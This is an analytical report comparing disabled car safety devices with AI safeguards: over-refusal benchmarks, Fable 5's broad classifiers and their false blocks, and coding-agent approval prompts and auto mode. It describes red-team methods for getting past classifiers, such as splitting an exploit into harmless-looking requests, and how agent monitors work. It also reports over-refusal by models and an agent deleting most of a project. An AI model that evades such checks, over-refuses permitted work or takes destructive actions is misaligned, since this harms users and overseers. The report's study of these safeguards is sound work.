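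Thatcham's figures fit this pattern. If each wrong reading on the MG began at a change of speed limit, it lasted on average about a third of the distance to the next change. That is a short distance, but long enough to set off a warning just after the driver has read the sign.

Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* points out that a speed limit reading that is too low frustrates drivers, while one that is too high can be dangerous. When the reading is too high, the system stays silent when it should warn, so the driver may never notice the mistake. Thatcham's figures combine both kinds of error. The company believes these errors lead drivers to switch the system off, which is plausible, but its road test measured accuracy, not what owners did. Better accuracy would also do little for the many drivers who told Which? that they did not need speed assistance.

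Euro NCAP now measures the accuracy of a car's speed limit display both by distance and by event, such as a change in the real or displayed limit. Until 2025, it used a 100 km test route. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires at least 2,000 km across three to five countries. A car earns two points if the displayed limit is right over more than 80% of the distance, and two more for accuracy by event. The event measure is an important check because at least 60% of the driving is on highways, where limits change less often.

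It may be lenient. The protocol prints the threshold for events as "80 -10%", which seems to mean that 70% is enough. If so, a car that scored as the MG did in Thatcham's test would earn all four points, but under a strict 80% threshold it would lose two of them. Thatcham's results might not carry over exactly, because Euro NCAP uses different roads and counts events only for the types of speed limit that the maker says the system can handle.

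### The seat-belt interlock

American regulators once required a safety device with no off switch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had planned to require airbags or automatic belts, which protect people without any action on their part. When those were delayed, the agency required an interlock on all 1974-model cars as an interim measure, starting on 15 August 1973, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004). The interlock kept the car from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. An earlier reminder system had proved easy to defeat, since it stayed silent if someone left the belt buckled or pulled out. The Detroit Bureau reports that carmakers had only six months to prepare for the interlock.

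Owners soon found ways around this device too. A reader of The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011) recalled that his father brought home a new Ford wagon, reached under the seat and unplugged the connector. That is one anecdote, but Automotive Fleet's *Seat belt usage down* also reports that many interlocks had been disconnected.

Many people thought the interlock infringed their freedom, and members of both houses of Congress gave speeches about the public's anger. On 27 October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that barred federal safety standards from requiring or permitting seat-belt interlocks. NHTSA dropped the requirement four days later, after 14.5 of the planned 24 months. The law also restricted milder measures, allowing NHTSA to require only a reminder chime of four to eight seconds. The Transportation Research Board found that limit still in force some three decades later.

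Automotive Fleet reports that in a government survey a few years after the repeal, 29.2% of people driving 1974 models wore belts, compared with 24.2% for 1975 models and 21.1% for 1976 models. People usually wear belts more in newer cars, and the survey found considerably lower use in models from 1964 to 1971. The agency attributed the higher figures for 1974 and 1975 to interlocks.

The device therefore seems to have had some lasting effect, perhaps eight percentage points if drivers of 1974 cars would otherwise have worn belts as often as drivers of 1976 cars. But about seven in ten drivers of 1974 cars were unbelted, even though those cars had been built not to start unless the driver was belted. The habit also did not spread, as belt use across all cars fell from 25% to 22% and then to about 20% over the three years up to the survey.

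### Reminders and belt laws

Carmakers remained free to install longer reminders. Ford was the first to do so in the United States, on some cars from model year 2000. Two decades later, IIHS researchers compared such reminders with a newer interlock that kept the driver from shifting into gear. Compared with a brief, intermittent reminder, a persistent one raised belt use by 34% and the interlock raised it by 16%, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Seat belt reminders as effective as interlocks* (2019). David Kidd, who led the study, had expected the interlock to do better. He said many people forget their belts, so a persistent reminder works well for them, while people determined not to wear one can sit on the belt or buckle it behind their back.

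An earlier IIHS study found the interlock more effective than an enhanced reminder, so it is not settled which works better. In that study, 6 of the 16 part-time belt users got around the gear-shift interlock at least once, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. They sat on the belt, waited for the system to deactivate or unbuckled during the trip. The interlock also initially blocked all 16 participants who said they always wore a belt, because they were used to shifting into gear before buckling up.

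Laws that punish people for not wearing a seat belt avoid that problem. New York passed the first in the United States in 1984, and by 2010 as many as 30 states let police stop a driver for that alone. *Motor Vehicle Safety* puts belt use at about 71% in 2000 and 85% in 2010, and attributes the rise partly to legislation. Better evidence comes from states that had let police enforce their belt law only after stopping a driver for something else. When they removed that restriction, belt use rose by 14%. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* cites an estimate that US belt laws save 10,000 lives a year.

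Enforcement can also work quickly. In 2018, Riyadh introduced cameras that automatically detected belt and phone violations. *The effectiveness of introducing detection cameras on compliance* reports that belt use rose from 33.9% to 75.8%, based on observations of 3,400 drivers. The study had no comparison city, but few other causes could double belt use in about a year.

So coercion can work, and the interlock probably failed more because of its design and timing. It interrupted careful drivers as well as careless ones, and it arrived in every new car at once, when most Americans did not wear belts. An owner could also disable it permanently by pulling out one plug, whereas someone who ignores a belt law risks a fine on every trip.

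## How AI safeguards come to block harmless requests

AI safeguards block people who pose no danger for two main reasons. A model may have learned to refuse requests that merely sound dangerous, or a developer may have given a classifier a wide safety margin. Anthropic's newest models rarely refuse a request just because of its wording. The false blocks that made Fable 5 notorious in 2026 seem to have come mostly from its classifiers.

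### Refusals based on wording

If the word "kill" appears mostly in the harmful examples that a developer uses to train a model to refuse, the model can do well in training by refusing whenever the word comes up. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to test whether models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful prompts for comparison. Without the harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. It was running with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. The researchers suspected that the model was oversensitive to particular words.

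OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues published in 2024, contains about 80,000 harmless requests that look suspicious. They used a language model to create these from harmful requests, and other models to check the results. The tested models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. One would expect this pattern if developers were mostly moving the threshold for refusal rather than improving the models' judgement.

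Percentages from such tests don't measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause one. The hardest part of OR-Bench has about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had already refused. If a model refused 30% of prompts like these, and one ordinary request in 500 resembled them, these refusals would affect only 0.06% of ordinary requests.

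By 2026, leading models' refusal rates on this kind of test were close to zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version of the model, gives results for harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and for harmful prompts, both across the same seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested each model both through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt and on its website, claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

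| Model | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai | Harmful prompts assisted, API | Harmful prompts assisted, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.3% | 0.80% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.7% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.1% | 0.46% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.3% | 0.47% |

The safety instructions cut the share of harmful prompts that Fable 5.1 helped with from 5.3% to about 0.5%. They also raised the share of harmless prompts it refused from zero to 0.34%. At these rates, adding the instructions to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause three or four false blocks. That trade-off is good on the test but less favorable in real traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer.

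On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless prompts than Fable 5 and helped with almost exactly the same share of harmful ones. Through the API, however, it helped with more harmful prompts than Fable 5. It also did worse there than Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs. The grading was strict, and many of the answers marked as harmful discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail.

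Anthropic ran all these tests with its classifiers off, so the results cover only the model's own refusals. Users of the finished product can be blocked much more often. Fable 5 by itself refused about one in 10,000 harmless prompts through the API, but with its classifiers on, it blocked ordinary school biology.

### Why a developer widens the safety margin

Like a model, a classifier can mistakenly react to a word out of context. But it also blocks many harmless requests by design. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands: clearly benign, probably benign, ambiguous, and clearly harmful. The probably benign band is the safety margin. Anthropic made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

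Lowering the score at which a classifier blocks requests catches harmful requests that happen to score low, and it also makes it harder for attackers to disguise theirs. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and an undisguised request for an attack tool scores 80. If the threshold is 70, a disguise has to lower the score by just over 10 points. If the threshold is 40, it has to lower the score by more than 40 points, which is probably much harder. But the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70.

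A wide margin also makes some narrow jailbreaks less serious, because a jailbreak that unlocks only one behaviour inside the margin has probably unlocked something harmless. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this category.

The size of the margin also affects what counts as a mistake. In the system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. But Anthropic may intend the classifier to block a vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus, because someone else could use the answer to do harm. That block would not count as a false positive, even though the researcher's request was harmless. A company can therefore report a low false-positive rate for a classifier that blocks most of the harmless work in a field.

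### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Distillation means training another model on Fable's answers, which could give a competitor similar abilities without the safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

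The cybersecurity classifiers covered attacks broadly, including the steps before and after a break-in, such as scouting a network and moving through it. In Anthropic's tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on such tasks, though the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

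Anthropic went further in biology. Its earlier models had classifiers that blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, because its models had become better at practical science and it worried about well-resourced attackers. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with looser safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. Researchers use this type of virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

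Harmful and harmless uses of biology are difficult to tell apart because medical research often involves dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. A classifier that receives only one step of such work may be unable to identify its purpose. At launch, Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries, harmless or not.

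According to the launch announcement, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct triggers, so it is not a false-block rate. It is also a share of sessions, not requests. If each session contained 20 requests and the classifiers triggered once in each affected session, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests.

Groups such as security researchers also meet more fallbacks than the average shows. If all the fallbacks went to one user in ten, and every user had the same number of sessions, those users would see a fallback in almost half of their sessions. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, who complained that Fable rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Another security specialist, Matt Suiche, said that asking it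 to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. These individual reports can't establish how often such tasks failed.

### Whether the early release was worth the false blocks

Anthropic knew that the broad classifiers would frustrate people. It argued that the alternative was to withhold Fable 5 from everybody for weeks or months, until it had better classifiers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still gives the safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable to all users.

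Releasing Fable 5 before the new biology classifier was ready gave users in other fields about 40 extra days of access. Anthropic replaced the classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, but nobody could use the model for almost three weeks of that time because a reported bypass had led to export controls and a suspension.

For biologists, the argument is fairly strong. If Anthropic had waited, biologists would have had Opus 4.8 during those weeks, and Opus 4.8 answered their blocked questions anyway, so they lost little apart from the irritation of paying for a model that would not work for them. The argument is weaker for programmers who were blocked halfway through a long piece of work, since they may have planned it around Fable 5 and then had part of it switched to another model. The argument also assumes that a delay was the only alternative. Anthropic could perhaps have launched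 with a narrower biology classifier that let school and medical questions through, but it had not yet developed one it trusted to do this.

The harm the company feared was also large because, by its own assessment, Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help with biological weapons that was not available elsewhere. If that is right, even a small reduction in the chance of such help could justify blocking many homework questions for two months, though it would not justify keeping the block once the company could tell homework from weapons research.

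### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an outside test of how often the broad classifiers blocked harmless questions. The tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, asking for only the letter of the answer. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all of them under the same conditions, which suggests the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from the way the tester sent the questions.

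The classifier blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes, and another about how long muscles take to restore their energy stores after hard exercise.

The 36% block rate means little outside the test because it depends on the choice of subjects. Half of the questions came from biology, chemistry and medicine, where Fable 5 blocked 72%, and the other half came from subjects where it blocked none. A tester who picked high-school biology and seven subjects from the second group might have reported 12.5%. The results for each subject are more informative, but each is based on only 15 questions. If the true block rate for computer security were 10%, there would still be a reasonable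 chance of seeing no blocks in 15 questions.

The sample is too small to confirm the tester's conclusion that the classifier reacted more strongly to introductory biology than to virology, which Anthropic presumably worries about more. If the classifier were equally likely to block both subjects, a gap at least as large as 15 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The simplest explanation for both results is Anthropic's own, that it had set the classifier to block nearly all biology.

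The absence of blocks in computer security seems to contradict what Palmiotti and Suiche reported. One possible explanation is that the cybersecurity classifiers flagged tasks rather than topics. An exam question about how an attack works does not require the model to do anything to a computer, whereas a request for code might. When Anthropic trained the classifiers for Fable 5.1, it gave more weight to long tasks that a model carries out with software tools, and it may have done the same for Fable 5.

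The test covers one setup at one time, and Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model. The test is undated, so it is uncertain which version of the classifier it measured, but a complete block on high-school biology fits the launch version much better than the August version.

### The revisions from July to November

Anthropic first made the safeguards stricter, adding a classifier for the technique in the reported bypass when it restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. According to the company, several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 found under the bypass. If so, the classifier blocked more harmless requests while adding little protection against real attacks,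 though it may have helped to get the export controls lifted.

The August revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The company rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what it should block and what it should allow. It asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them.

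After the update, Fable 5 could help with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and more of doctors' clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. *Anthropic's Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026)* presents it partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also mentions 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, but this is probably the August improvement rather than a further cut, because Fable 5.1 has the same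 biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to the system card.

Fable 5.2, in November, made about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in the early tests that Pogorelec reported.

The three reductions can't be added together, because they cover different subjects and start from different versions, but they allow a rough estimate. If Fable 5 made 100 blocks at launch, all in biology, the August update would leave 15 and Fable 5.2 about 7. If all 100 were in cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 would leave 40 and Fable 5.2 about 18. For any mixture of the two, Fable 5.2 would leave between about 7 and 18.

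This assumes that people kept asking the same things, that the 60% held for everyone and that each percentage applied equally to both subjects. It also assumes that Anthropic measured the 60% against the launch version. If it used the stricter version from July, more of the original blocks would remain. Even so, the number of blocks probably fell by well over half in five months.

### Better detection or looser rules

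The two causes of the August drop, new rules and a better detector, are hard to separate.

Anthropic meant the launch classifier to block most biology, so allowing questions about giraffes first required changing the rules. The new rules were more complicated, and applying them took a better classifier. Blocking nearly everything in a field only requires recognising the field, but letting a student learn how viruses reproduce while stopping someone who wants to alter a virus requires much finer distinctions.

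Fable 5.1 most clearly loosens the safeguards on vulnerability finding, the search for security flaws in software. It lets all users search for flaws in source code, the code programmers write, but still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the files a computer runs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the binary. The distinction is imperfect, since much widely used software has public source code and some defenders have to examine binaries, but a classifier can check which form the code is in without knowing who the user is. If Herman Õunapuu's tool was reading his product's source code, Fable 5.1's rules would allow the search that led to his block.

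Better detection may explain the results for defensive coding, such as patching known flaws, writing secure code and responding to an attack. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to select purely defensive sessions and checked how many of them each set of classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. The classifiers were never meant to block such work, so the drop can't come only from adding defensive coding to the list of permitted uses.

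Looser rules could still have contributed. Patching a flaw looks a lot like searching for one, so a classifier that has to block searching will also block some patching as a safety margin. Once searching is allowed, patching is no longer close to what the classifier has to block. Anthropic itself credits its revised policy with making the reduction possible, so an unknown share of the 60% comes from each kind of change.

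The system card also states that Anthropic kept a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks. So the company permitted more in one area but was more cautious near the boundary than it had been with Opus 5. As models become more capable, Anthropic may have to keep improving its detectors just to keep false blocks from rising.

Anthropic published much more about missed harms for cybersecurity than for biology.

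| Revision | Reported change in blocks | What Anthropic changed | Evidence on missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, Fable 5 | More false blocks in coding, no figure | Added a classifier for one technique | Over 99% of uses of that technique blocked |
| August, Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | New rules and a retrained biology classifier | Classifier still "generally" triggers, no rate |
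| September, Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users | Permitted flaw-finding in source code, revised the classifiers | Several tests, with little sign of weaker protection |
| November, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks in early tests | Released a new version | Anthropic states that the safeguards are as robust as before |

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the classifiers on examples of harmful cyber requests and reports that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they flagged essentially all of the examples. The examples came from categories that the new rules still prohibit, so the test would not reveal harm from permitting source-code searches. A saturated test also can't show whether one classifier is slightly better than another.

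Tests with deliberate attacks are more demanding. In one, an automated attacker had 400 calls to complete a harmful task, could see when the classifiers blocked it, and could go back and try another way. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. The security company Gray Swan tried its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries and got useful information on only two, both dual-use. Because it had no successes on the 100 harmful queries, that attacker's true success rate on such queries is probably below 3%.

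Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help exploit known flaws, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and four of these sessions produced a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. The requests to Fable 5.1 did not reveal the target or the overall aim, and when the testers stated the aim, the safeguards blocked the request. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If that is true, the four cases did little to reduce safety, but they show that a classifier can apply its rules correctly to every request and still miss the harm.

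The August announcement gives no comparable numbers for biology. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content and on dual-use research, but "generally" could mean that it misses one harmful request in 1,000 or one in 20. Publishing the exact rate might help attackers a little, but publishing a comparison with the old classifier on the same test would reveal less and still show whether protection had changed.

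At launch, nearly all biology requests fell back to another model, but by September an Anthropic help page listed biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Blocks on professional virology and toxicology are intended, however, so they would not count as false positives under the system card's definition. The low rate is good news for students and patients, but a vaccine researcher without special access could still have most of a day's questions sent to another model.

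## Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. Many agents ask for the user's approval before they act. These approval prompts are the AI safeguard most like a lane departure warning. They mainly protect the user's own files and accounts, they usually interrupt something harmless, and the user can dismiss them unread or turn them off.

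### Ways for an agent to get permission

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code could at first read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, use the network or run a command in the shell (a text interface for controlling a computer). Each prompt shows the proposed action, and the user allows or rejects it.

Users can reduce prompts with an allow-list, a set of rules naming actions that the agent may take without asking. A narrow rule might allow one program that formats code. A rule that allows any Python script removes most of the protection, because a script can delete files or send them to a stranger.

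Claude Code also has an option, "dangerously-skip-permissions", that skips every approval prompt. Programmers often call this "YOLO mode".

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, so most actions inside it need no approval. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files but write only inside the project's workspace, and it has no network access by default. The newest option, auto mode, has a classifier review the riskier actions instead of the user.

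Coding agents differ in which actions they ask users to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six of them. Codex, Cursor and OpenCode edit project files without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the Copilot agent in VS Code ask first.

### How many prompts users approve or skip

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

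Many users have also written rules to reduce prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one if those percentages refer to all active users, but about half did if they refer only to rule-writers.

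A quarter of interactive coding-agent sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts. For comparison, the most recent US observational count found lane-assistance systems turned off in 13% of cars.

People skip more approval prompts as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without asking about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Some of the increase may come from cautious people giving up the tool before they reach 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so many of them have probably moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Users who watch this way can still correct a bad design decision, but they may not interrupt in time to stop the agent from deleting a folder.

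Users usually skip approval prompts because there are so many of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

Skipping approval prompts can lead to serious damage. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. In another report, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project. The 80 reports don't establish how much skipping prompts raises the risk, because nobody knows what share of all sessions ran without them over the same period.

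### What a high approval rate shows

If 3 in every 100 proposed actions deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Dangerous actions are probably much rarer than that, so even a careful user would approve nearly everything. To find out whether users are careless, researchers have to check how they respond to the few prompts they should reject.

Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Researchers who checked the overrides against medical guidelines judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

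One of those studies shows that the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts related to kidney function. The researchers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was studying. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

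The experiment is good evidence that many people approve prompts without reading them, but it may exaggerate how many do so at work. The testers were in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. Research on browser warnings had the same problem. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task.

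Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Of the 107 programmers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About three-quarters said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If everyone who said they read carefully caught every dangerous command, and nobody else caught any, users would still stop only about half.

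Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lower for each individual type, ranging from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions this way than those who had not (70% compared with 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long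 people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

### Habituation and the design of warnings

People respond less to a signal as it repeats, which psychologists call habituation. In Anthropic's experiment, testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may account for some of the drop. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of programmers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

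Browser warnings provide more evidence from ordinary use. Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013. The table shows how often users clicked through to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | about 10% | about 25% |
| SSL | 33% | 70% |

A malware or phishing warning means the site is on a list of sites that spread malicious software or trick people into giving up passwords. The list is almost never wrong. An SSL warning means the browser can't verify the site's identity, which may be due to an attack or to a harmless mistake in how the owner set up the site. In both browsers, people were much more likely to heed the more reliable malware and phishing warnings.

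Chrome users bypassed SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users, and differences in the warnings' reliability don't readily explain the gap. The two warnings looked different, and Firefox's took three clicks to bypass, while Chrome's took one. But extra clicks can't be the whole explanation, because Chrome's malware warning took more clicks to bypass than Firefox's and people still bypassed it more often.

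Firefox saved an exception by default, whereas Chrome showed the SSL warning on every visit. Someone who visited the same badly configured site ten times would therefore add ten click-throughs to Chrome's total and only one to Firefox's. This difference may explain part of the gap, though Chrome users may also have learned to click without reading because they saw the warning repeatedly.

Google's later redesign of the Chrome warning is better evidence that design matters, because it compares users of the same browser. The new version used visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share of users who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%.

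*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Zhong et al., 2026) reports that most approval prompts in coding agents show a raw command on a single line. It gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. A user could read that prompt carefully and still not know what the command would do. Uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 reports.

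Users seem to pay more attention when they have something meaningful to judge. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. They may often reject plans because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't prove that they would notice a dangerous one. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers who inspected line-by-line displays of code changes. These developers were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files, though they may simply be more careful people.

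### Sandboxes and automatic approval

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Codex and GitHub Copilot also approve actions automatically inside a sandbox.

Sandboxes can also frustrate users by blocking tests or other legitimate work that needs files outside the permitted area. Many agents then offer to run the command again without the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off altogether. Even with the sandbox on, the agent can damage any file it has permission to change.

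Auto mode lets the agent read files without a check. It also allows edits inside the project, because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files and can undo changes. Most other actions go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

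The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage rechecks the flagged actions. Adding it cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%.

A false block is only a small inconvenience to the user here, because Claude receives the refusal with the reason and usually finds another way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

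The 0.4% comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' sessions, but the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real dangerous actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate also depends heavily on the kind of danger. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because agents made unsafe changes by editing project files, and the classifier does not check those edits.

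| Dangerous actions in the test | Share auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Commands that the paid testers also saw | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The chance of a false block also grows with the number of actions in a session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a refusal by the classifier, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so most of Gusto's refusals could be mistakes.

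Automatic approval might also help by leaving people fewer prompts, so they can pay more attention to each. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model approved the safest actions and left the rest to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

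| Who decided | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model first, then the user | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People who saw fewer prompts did not judge them any better. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause fatigue, so the experiment doesn't rule out that fewer prompts would help over a full working day. Approving an excessive action was also not always careless. More than 80% of people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. The third group could have decided in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules.

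Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026, arguing that it was at least as safe as manual approval. It cites the experiment with testers and data from real sessions in May and June that its safety system had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The session data is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the system may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

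Counting the people who skip prompts strengthens the case for auto mode. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts, and dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, prompts can stop at most 75% of those actions, even if users judge every prompt they see correctly. A classifier that catches 83% would do better, as long as the people who now skip prompts leave it on. If the classifier caught only 70%, the people who see prompts would have to catch 93% to match it, far more than the testers did.

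This calculation makes skipping look worse than it is if many of those sessions run in sandboxes. It also assumes a miss rate closer to Anthropic's than to the 81% for ambiguous tasks. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

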